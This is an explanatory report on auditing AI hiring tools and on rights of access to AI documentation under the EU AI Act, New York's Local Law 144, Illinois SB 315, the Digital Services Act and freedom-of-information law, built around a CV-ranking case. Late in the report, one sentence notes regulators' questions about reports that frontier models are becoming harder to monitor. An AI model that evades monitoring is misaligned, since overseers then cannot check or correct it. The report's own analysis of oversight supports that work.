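Completed assessments give the sceptics some support, although the examples here are single cases and cannot show how common the problems are. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, reports that FC Barcelona itself rated 14 of 17 risks as low in a data protection assessment and was still fined under Article 35. The fine does not prove that all 14 ratings were wrong, but an auditor should not treat low ratings as proof of compliance.

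The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff manage their workload on employment insurance claims shows a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30. On today's scale, the mitigation score would be 38% of the maximum, below the 80% needed for a deduction, so the department's safeguards did not lower its score. The system was at Level I, which meant no peer review, no notice to claimants and no analysis of how it might affect women and men differently. The low level may well have been right, but the department's own answers decided how much outside scrutiny the system would get, and no peer reviewer would check those answers for errors.

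Comparing Canadian assessments over time is difficult because the questionnaire keeps changing. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, compared with 65 and 41 now. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reported that the team in charge called the questionnaire a work in progress. A score of 30 from several years ago may not be equivalent to a 30 today, so an auditor needs to know which version the department used.

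The EU's official form for fundamental rights impact assessments is still a draft, so there are no completed assessments on it. Mantelero (2024) proposed key elements for a template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. The European Commission announced the AI Office's draft template on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, along with an explanatory notice on who must carry out an assessment and when. The AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), and the template's questions follow the order of Article 27 of the AI Act.

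The public can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked organisations to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, organisations will have to use it and send the completed form to the market surveillance authority. Until then, an auditor who finds an assessment in a different format should judge it by the list in Article 27 and not treat the draft's wording as a legal requirement.

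### Turning predictions into tests

An auditor can use even a mediocre assessment, because each harm it predicts and each measure it promises is a statement that other evidence might contradict. Suppose the employer's assessment contains these four:

| Statement | Test | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "We will use the tool only for engineering and administrative posts." | List the posts that appear in the ranking logs | Rankings for sales posts |
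| "People returning to work may rank lower, so we will check the rates every month." | Recalculate the monthly rates by career gap and compare them with the employer's reports | Missing months, or a large difference that nobody investigated |
| "A recruiter will review every rejection." | Compare the number of rejections with the recruiter's hours, and check when someone opened each CV | Rejections that went out before anyone had opened the CV |
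| "Rejected applicants can ask for a second review." | Read the rejection emails and follow a sample of requests from arrival to reply | Emails that do not mention the review, or replies without one |

Simple arithmetic may be enough to show that a promise is unrealistic. The tool rejects 8,000 of the 10,000 applications each year. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 670 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work. If the employer gave the job to one recruiter for one day a week, she would have about two and a half minutes for each application. That might be enough time to glance at every CV, but hardly enough to reconsider the tool's judgement. A lack of complaints would not show that the reviews worked, because applicants who don't know about the second review will not ask for one.

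The auditor also has to look for harms the employer did not predict. One way is to draw 200 rejected applications at random and ask two experienced recruiters to judge them without seeing names or the tool's scores. If they consider 20 applicants suitable, the tool probably rejects about 800 suitable people a year, with a 95% range of roughly 500 to 1,100. The auditor can then check what those 20 have in common. If 12 of them have a career gap, compared with 27 of the other 180, the tool is probably still penalising gaps.

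If the employer's assessment never mentioned career gaps, the auditor should next read the vendor's instructions for use. The employer may have ignored a warning in them, or the vendor may have known about the problem since January 2028 and not told the employer.

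## How information is divided between developers and deployers

The employer depended on the vendor for a warning about career gaps, because the vendor had the test results and the employer had only the applications and the rankings. The model developer had neither, although its model was what inferred the gaps from phrases such as "returning to work". No company in the recruitment case holds the whole record:

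| Information | Model developer | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general-purpose model's training data | Yes | A short description | No |
| Ranking instructions, scoring rules and test results | No | Yes | Whatever the vendor passes on |
| Ranking logs | Perhaps the prompts, if it runs the model | If it runs the tool | If it runs the tool or the vendor shares them |
| Each applicant's sex | No | Only if the employer shares it | If it asks applicants |
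| The cut-off score, and how recruiters use the rankings | No | Perhaps the cut-off | Yes |
| Who got an interview or a job | No | No | Yes |

An auditor who examines only one of these companies may find nothing wrong, even if the system as a whole treats people unequally. Suppose the vendor checks whether men and women are equally likely to score in the top half of applicants. At this employer they are, with 2,500 of each in the top half. But more men than women have very high or very low scores, and the employer shortlists only the top fifth. That difference alone could produce the year's shortlist of 1,150 men and 850 women.

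An auditor of the vendor would find an honest test with a good result, and an auditor of the employer would find that it applied the same cut-off to everyone. Someone can see the problem only by combining the vendor's scores with the employer's cut-off and a record of each applicant's sex. For this, the two companies need a shared applicant number, which is much easier to set up before the first CV arrives.

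### The AI Act's links between the companies

Four articles of the EU AI Act require companies to pass information along this chain. In the version adopted in 2024, they work like this:

| Article | Who informs whom | What they must pass on | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Model developer to vendor | Documentation that gives a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations | It leaves out the reasons for training decisions |
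| 25 | Any supplier of a component to the vendor | The information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply, as set out in a written agreement | The vendor has to negotiate the agreement |
| 13 | Vendor to employer | Instructions for use, with known risks and, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups | The vendor judges what is appropriate |
| 26 | Employer to vendor | Risks and serious incidents that the employer identifies | The employer may not look for them |

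The vendor is legally responsible for showing that its tool complies, even when the model developer holds the evidence. Punzi and colleagues consider Article 53 too weak to secure that evidence for the vendor and see more promise in the written agreements under Article 25. The Act provides for the AI Office to issue voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it had issued none when they wrote their paper.

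The employer sends less information back to the vendor. Under Article 26, the employer must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and tell the vendor if it has reason to think the tool poses a risk. An employer that never calculates its shortlisting rates by sex may have nothing to report. The article does not require the employer to send the vendor routine figures on who got interviews or jobs, so the vendor can monitor the effect of its career-gap fix on real applicants only if the contract provides for it.

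Under Article 25, a company also takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its compliance assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

If the employer retrained the CV-ranking tool on its own past hires, it could become the provider and have to give the authorities a technical file on a tool it did not design. The vendor would have to cooperate and supply the necessary information. An employer whose recruiters use an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs could also become a provider, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The chatbot's developer may not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn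 the chatbot into a high-risk system.

### A vendor that fine-tunes an open model

Punzi and colleagues analysed a tool that uses another company's model without training it further. The links are weaker if the vendor downloads an openly released model and fine-tunes it on data about an engineering firm's past hires.

Under the open-source exemption in Article 53, the developer may not have to give the vendor any documentation. Article 25 still requires a written agreement between them, because its exemption for suppliers of free and open-source components expressly excludes general-purpose models. In practice, the vendor accepted a standard licence when it downloaded the model, and the developer may not know that the vendor exists.

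Fine-tuning probably does not make the vendor the provider of a general-purpose model either. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company becomes the provider when it modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A vendor that fine-tunes on a few thousand CVs uses a tiny fraction of that. It must document its own tool and fine-tuning data, but it may learn little about the original training data beyond the summary that every developer of a general-purpose model must publish.

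The vendor does get the weights, so it can keep the exact version it used, and an auditor can run the same 4,000 test CVs through the model before and after fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned model marks people down for career gaps, the cause is probably in the records of past hires, which the vendor has. If both models do, the cause is probably in the original training data or the vendor's instructions to the model. The auditor can rewrite the instructions and test again, but cannot inspect training data that the developer has kept private.

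### New York's law on hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) places all its duties on employers rather than on the vendors of screening tools, partly because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. It prohibits employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

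The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For women in the recruitment case, it is 17% ÷ 23%, or about 0.74. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer in New York could publish 0.74 and continue to use the tool. However, a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

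For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In the example of the spread-out scores, the ratio of those shares would be 1.00, while the employer's actual cut-off produced a ratio of 0.74.

The rules also let a vendor pool data from several employers. Suppose the vendor combines this employer's 10,000 applications with 40,000 from other employers, where half the applicants were women and the tool shortlisted 20% of each sex. The pooled shortlisting rates are 20.6% for men (5,150 of 25,000) and 19.4% for women (4,850 of 25,000), for an impact ratio of 0.94. The employer could post that figure on its website without calculating its own ratio.

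### Few published audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily job seekers could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate could differ for other employers. The Ada Lovelace Institute found only around 20 employers in the whole city that had published an audit.

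The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same tool and only one be covered, depending on how their recruiters treat the scores. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that replied to the researchers said it did not. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

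Some employers may also have hidden bad results. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. A lawyer might well recommend this, since the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

### What auditors could get from vendors

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. One auditor called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance and said they had to be aggressive to get data from a vendor. Two said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from getting the data they needed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave it to the auditor, or to a future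 standards body, to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

Employers' records also had gaps. One employer had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. If it assigned sex to individual applicants at random, the impact ratio would be close to 1 whether or not the tool was biased. Other auditors reported that people guessed sex or race from names, which the city prohibits. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave "stellar results".

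The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some of the auditors who had published reports declined to take part. Auditors also have a commercial interest in better access. The interviews are good evidence that vendors and non-disclosure agreements have obstructed audits, but they cannot show how often.

The published reports have similar gaps. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 44 reports they could find up to early November 2024, which covered 116 audits. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. The researchers could not identify the job or position in 62% of audits, and 83% of audits were missing the sex or race of some applicants.

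Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the results. If n applicants are known to be women, the tool selected s of them, and the sex of x other applicants is unknown, the true selection rate for women is between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). In an example in the city's rules, the tool selected 555 of 1,181 women, and the sex or race of another 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were women, the rate for women would be between 39% and 56%. The men's rate is 48%, so the impact ratio, which the city gives as 0.979, could be between 0.81 and 1.17. The extremes are unlikely, but in several real audits more applicants had missing data than complete data.

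Most of the apparent disagreement between the studies about how often results were bad could come from what they counted. Wright and colleagues found nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about half of all reports of that size would contain at least one. None of the low ratios in the larger study came from comparing men and women alone, so a report with a ratio of 0.74 for women would have stood out.

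### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department.

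Weak enforcement makes it harder to say what caused the law's poor results. Employers might have pressed their vendors harder for data if they had expected fines, and the broad exemptions gave many a reason not to ask. Local Law 144 therefore does not prove that a duty on employers alone must fail. But the auditors who met resistance from vendors were working for employers that had decided to comply, and the lack of a legal duty on vendors hindered those audits.

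The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. One is to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which would give it evidence beyond the published summaries. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois has gone further by regulating the outcome. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that amendments in force there since January 2026 prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require notice that an employer is using AI. An Illinois employer with a ratio of 0.74 would have a stronger reason to ask its vendor for an explanation, but would still depend on the vendor to provide one.

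### What an employer can put in a contract

An employer can use its contract with the vendor to demand access that the law doesn't require the vendor to give. An audit clause gives the employer's auditor the right to inspect the vendor's records and test the tool. The clause should name the records, such as test reports, version histories and ranking logs, and set a deadline for providing them. It should also override any non-disclosure agreement that would keep the records from the auditor, and remain in force after the contract ends, because applicants may complain later. The vendor can't grant access to the model developer's files unless its own contract with the developer gives it that right.

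The employer can also make documentation a condition of purchase. It usually has the most leverage before it signs, when it can still choose another vendor. In the recruitment case, it could have insisted on seeing the test results by sex and career gap, at the cut-off it planned to use, and on receiving notice before the vendor changed the underlying model. It would then have known how the tool treated applicants with career gaps before it ranked anyone.

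The third option is escrow, where a neutral company stores a copy of the vendor's material and releases it in agreed circumstances, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code. For the CV-ranking tool, the vendor would need to deposit every released version, with its instructions, scoring rules and test data. A vendor that had fine-tuned an open model could include the weights, so an auditor could rerun January's applications years later, but a vendor that sends CVs to a closed model over the internet has no weights to deposit. The employer should also pay someone to check that the deposited version runs, because an incomplete copy may go unnoticed until the vendor no longer exists.

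Even powerful buyers can struggle to get such terms. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) found that suppliers often have considerable bargaining power in contract negotiations, and recommended special clauses to make them disclose more about their systems. The paper drew on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia and a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

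A small employer has much less bargaining power. Suppose it pays €15,000 a year for the tool, and supporting an audit would take the vendor's staff 20 days at €600 a day. The audit would cost the vendor €12,000, most of a year's revenue from that customer, so the vendor might prefer to lose the sale rather than accept a contract clause requiring it to support audits. A bank that pays €500,000 a year could get the same clause without much trouble. A small employer may also have nobody who knows what to ask for, and the vendor may have just as little power to get information from the model developer.

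Standard clauses help with the lack of expertise. Punzi and colleagues mention two sets, one drafted for public buyers with the European Commission's support and one from the Society for Computers and Law. The clauses do not give a small employer more leverage, but it can gain some by joining with other customers. If 20 customers commissioned one audit of the vendor, they could offer to pay the vendor's €12,000, which would come to €600 each. The auditor would have to report each employer's shortlisting rates separately, because pooling the figures could again turn 0.74 into 0.94.

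An employer that gets no documents from its vendor can still record each applicant's sex (if the applicant chooses to give it), the post, the score, the cut-off, the date and the recruiter's decision. With these records, an auditor could at least establish whether the gap between men and women arose in the tool's ranking or in the recruiter's decisions.

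## Who has a legal right to see the documents

The AI Act gives the employer no general right to see the vendor's technical file if the vendor refuses, and an auditor hired by the employer has no such right either. The Act gives access mainly to public authorities and notified bodies. Other laws give access to company records to the auditors that large companies must hire. Public audit offices have a right to see government records, and so, within limits, does anyone who asks. How effective these rights are depends partly on what a company risks by refusing.

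### National market surveillance authorities

Each EU member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its developer used to train, validate and test it, but only where this is relevant and as far as their work requires. This access can be remote. In the recruitment case, the authority could obtain the vendor's 4,000 test CVs and repeat the January 2028 test.

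Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons for its request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

What counts as source code is unclear when a tool is built on a general-purpose model. Article 74 does not mention model weights. The vendor's instructions to the model are also hard to classify, because they may be a page of ordinary English yet determine much of the ranking. The authority can have them at once if they are documentation, but has to try everything else first if they are code. Annex IV requires the vendor to explain the tool's logic and main design choices, which supports treating the instructions as documentation, but a vendor could argue that they are code.

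The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also lets authorities inspect premises without warning and buy products under a cover identity. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do both remotely where appropriate. An official could therefore sign up as an ordinary customer and submit pairs of CVs. In the manipulation experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the developer cheated by giving the auditor a response to a different input. A vendor that couldn't tell which customer was the auditor would have to do this to every customer.

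The rule on full access covers only the files of the provider, here the vendor. But Article 74 extends the general powers to everyone the Act regulates, including deployers, so the authority can also demand relevant documents from the employer. It would need them because the vendor's file cannot show which applicants got an interview.

Under Article 99 of the Act, a vendor that refuses to demonstrate its compliance on request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers is €7.5 million or 1%. Large companies face the higher of the two figures and small ones the lower, so a small vendor with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000 for refusing and €40,000 for misleading the authority. The maximum fine is lower for misleading the authority than for refusing, but a vendor that lied to hide a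 breach could be fined for the breach as well.

Vendors of recruitment tools do not have to write technical documentation until 2 December 2027, so authorities will have little to demand before then. Even after that date, Article 74 does not require an authority to examine any particular system's documentation.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

An equality body, which promotes or enforces equal treatment, would have a strong reason to investigate why the employer shortlisted 23% of men and 17% of women. Under the original AI Act, it could have requested the documentation directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the July 2026 amendment, it has to ask that authority for the documents. The authority must grant access if the equality body needs the material for its work and, where necessary, must request it from the vendor or employer "without undue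 delay".

The extra step could delay an investigation if the authority is short of staff. The amendment also widened the right, as the two versions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* show. The old wording covered documentation on the high-risk uses in Annex III, while the new covers "any information or documentation" under the Act and leaves the equality body's powers under national law intact.

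If the documents do not settle whether someone broke the law, the equality body can make a reasoned request for technical tests. The market surveillance authority must then organise them within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. Such tests would suit the recruitment case well, because even if the file contained an honest report of equal accuracy for men and women, a new test at the employer's own cut-off might reveal the difference.

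The best evidence could still be lost through delay. Suppose the tool ranks a woman's application on 10 January and the employer keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum. She complains to the equality body in April, the equality body writes to the authority in June, and the authority contacts the employer at the end of July. By then the employer may have lawfully deleted the log. An equality body that expects to need the logs would do well to ask on the day the complaint arrives that the employer keep them, even if it cannot yet compel the employer to hand them over.

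### Notified bodies and self-assessment

No outsider needs to read the vendor's file before the tool goes on sale. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and under the European Commission's *Article 43* developers check their own compliance in all of them, including recruitment, except biometrics. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, however, product safety law often requires an outside check.

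The developer of a biometric system can assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission may issue in their place. Otherwise a notified body must assess it. Because the standards are late, the first developers to go through this process may have to use a notified body.

The notified body's access grows in stages, which the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out:

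1. It examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
2. It can require the developer to supply more evidence or carry out more tests.
3. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. If all other reasonable means prove insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including the relevant parameters, subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

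The last stage gives broader access than Article 74, which lets national authorities see source code but does not mention parameters. The notified body can also enter the premises where the developer designs and tests the system, and it carries out periodic audits after issuing a certificate.

A developer that withholds evidence from a notified body is unlikely to get a certificate, and without one it cannot lawfully sell the system. This is a more immediate threat than a fine because every week of delay costs the developer money. The developer chooses its own notified body and could be tempted to look for a lenient one. Annex VII makes that somewhat harder by requiring the developer to declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body.

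The Commission can extend outside checks to recruitment and the other self-assessed areas without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the checks. Even a few random inspections by national authorities would help it decide, because it cannot judge how well self-assessment prevents harm from files that nobody has read.

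### The AI Office and AI systems

The EU's July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in products covered by EU safety law and some systems used by police and courts.

The national authority supervises the CV-ranking tool because the vendor built it on another company's model. If the model developer sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise it. The employer using that tool would still answer to the national authority, so investigating one shortlist could involve two regulators. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, but must state the facts and its reasons. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether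 it will act.

For these systems, the AI Office can request documents in two ways. A company does not have to answer a "simple request", but any answer must be correct and not misleading. A request by formal decision is binding, and the company can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. If staff obstruct an inspection, national authorities must help the AI Office and can call the police.

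A company that ignores a binding request risks a fine and a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €7.3 billion a year, or €20 million a day, the penalty could reach €1 million a day until it complied. Because the daily penalty keeps adding up, it gives a company more reason to comply quickly than a one-off fine it has already paid.

The AI Office also has an express power to order a company to keep data and documents. The amendment lists this power in addition to those of a national authority, which suggests that the Act does not give it to national authorities, though national law may. The AI Office could use such an order at the start of an investigation to stop a company from deleting ranking logs.

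Private auditors can also benefit from these powers, because the AI Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. An appointed auditor would have the backing of a regulator that can impose penalties. But the AI Office can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could not count on receiving it for a discrimination case. She could still read the AI Office's published decision, which must name the company and give the main findings.

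### The AI Office and general-purpose models

Different articles cover general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can request a model developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The model documentation form has no field for test results, but the AI Office can request them as further information, along with the developer's bias tests, which the vendor of the CV-ranking tool has no automatic right to see.

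If documents are not enough, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause.

The AI Office can request information from model developers, the first of three powers it can use in sequence, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer can be fined for not responding or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also restrict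 a model's access to the EU market.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission asked dozens of companies for information after a series of incidents.

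Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office titled its requests "Simple request for information", but that they were not so simple. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, who represents model developers, found the AI Office "very cooperative" before August, but now thinks it expects developers to have their documentation ready. The title could cause confusion because a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system. For models, Article 91 doesn't distinguish simple requests from other requests, so a model developer would be unwise to assume it could ignore one.

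In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

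Requests like these can produce evidence that no outside auditor could get by using a model, but the answers are still the companies' own accounts. Three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers made the same point about the Act's most demanding duties in an open letter that Uuk also describes. They want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, for instance about how much computing power they use, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

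The vendor of the CV-ranking tool may have a more immediate option, because the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, as well as tools for complaints and whistleblowers. If the model's developer ignored the vendor's questions about the training data, the vendor could report this, but doing so would not entitle it to see the developer's full file.

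### Auditors that AI developers must hire

Illinois is the first US state to require developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an outside auditor. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state's House of Representatives had passed it by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From 1 January 2028, each company must pay for an audit every year. The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result.

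The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting copying or even note-taking. An auditor who cannot take notes on a test result will struggle to justify a finding about it months later, so the two sides need to agree on a usable record before the work starts.

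The Act does not specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary". An auditor might want the emails behind a decision to release a model, while the company offers only the final approval. The auditor's report must describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed, so readers should be able to see what kinds of evidence the auditor used. Only the state's attorney general can take a company to court over a breach of the Act.

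The audit criteria may limit these audits more than the auditor's access does. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, which requires it to write and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, such as testing for catastrophic risk and protecting its model weights. But the company sets its own thresholds, so one with lax thresholds could pass even if the auditor had complete access. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, and could use that part of the report to raise broader concerns.

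The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets the redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version, although the company must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The Act exempts any unredacted reports that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might receive some. Without the full text, the attorney general would find it hard to judge whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

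California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover much the same companies but do not require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2027, with audits and frameworks from January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
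| Independent audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California and New York, a company must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but this requirement doesn't give any outsider a right to see documents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while enabling government bodies to check their claims. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

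The penalties in all three states are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. A developer determined to keep a document from its Illinois auditor could easily afford the penalty. It might still cooperate, because a published report that mentioned missing evidence could worry customers and investors.

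None of these audits would help the woman whose application the tool rejected. The Illinois audit may cover the developer of the underlying model, but it concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU already makes audits compulsory under its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms rather than AI developers. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover duties such as assessing the risks of recommendation algorithms. LinkedIn must be audited, but a vendor of a CV-ranking tool would normally be far too small to qualify.

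Article 37 of that law requires the platform to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. This access is broader than in Illinois. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why.

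Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024. In some of them, the auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors have good reasons not to prejudge an official investigation, but readers learned least about some of the most disputed practices as a result. Readers could at least see these gaps, because the law requires auditors to explain what they leave out. Without that requirement, readers could more easily mistake an unexamined duty for one that the platform had met.

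An auditor with a right of access may still not make full use of it. The platform selects and pays its auditor, as the developer does in Illinois, so these audits have the same conflict of interest as any other audit a company commissions.

### Public audit offices

Many countries have a national audit office that checks how the government spends money and runs its services. These offices can usually inspect a ministry's records without its consent. The Netherlands Court of Audit was among the first to use such powers to examine algorithms. In 2021 it published criteria for auditing them, covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics.

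The Court then applied them to nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three met all its basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks, unauthorised access, and poor control over an algorithm's performance. Because the Court chose the nine, the results can't show how often government algorithms fail. But the audit shows that an outside body with access to internal records can test many kinds of control, whereas a campaign group could test only the outputs.

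For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court later asked 70 public organisations which AI systems they used or were working on. They listed 433. Only about 5% of these appeared in the government's public register of algorithms, so an auditor who relied on the register to decide what to examine would have missed most of them. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. These figures come from the organisations' own answers, so the true number of systems could be higher.

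The Court cannot fine a ministry that ignores its findings. It reports to parliament, which can question the minister. Its authority is also limited to public money and public tasks, so it could examine a ministry's use of the CV-ranking tool but not the private employer's. If the ministry had never obtained the vendor's test results, the Court would see that they were missing from the ministry's files but might still be unable to obtain them.

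### Freedom of information and personal data

Members of the public can use freedom-of-information laws to request documents from public bodies, usually without having to explain why they want them. In the UK, someone whose request is refused can complain to the ICO, which oversees freedom of information as well as data protection, and then appeal to a tribunal.

One such request led the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to release an internal fairness analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, according to the Guardian's *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud* (2024). The analysis covered a machine learning system that the department used to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. It found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to characteristics such as age, disability and nationality.

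The charity could not have established this by using the system, because it had no access to the claims or the investigation results. But the department withheld details such as which age groups the system flagged too often, saying that fraudsters could exploit them. The department's analysis also did not cover race or sex, and a freedom-of-information request cannot fill that gap because it can only produce documents that exist.

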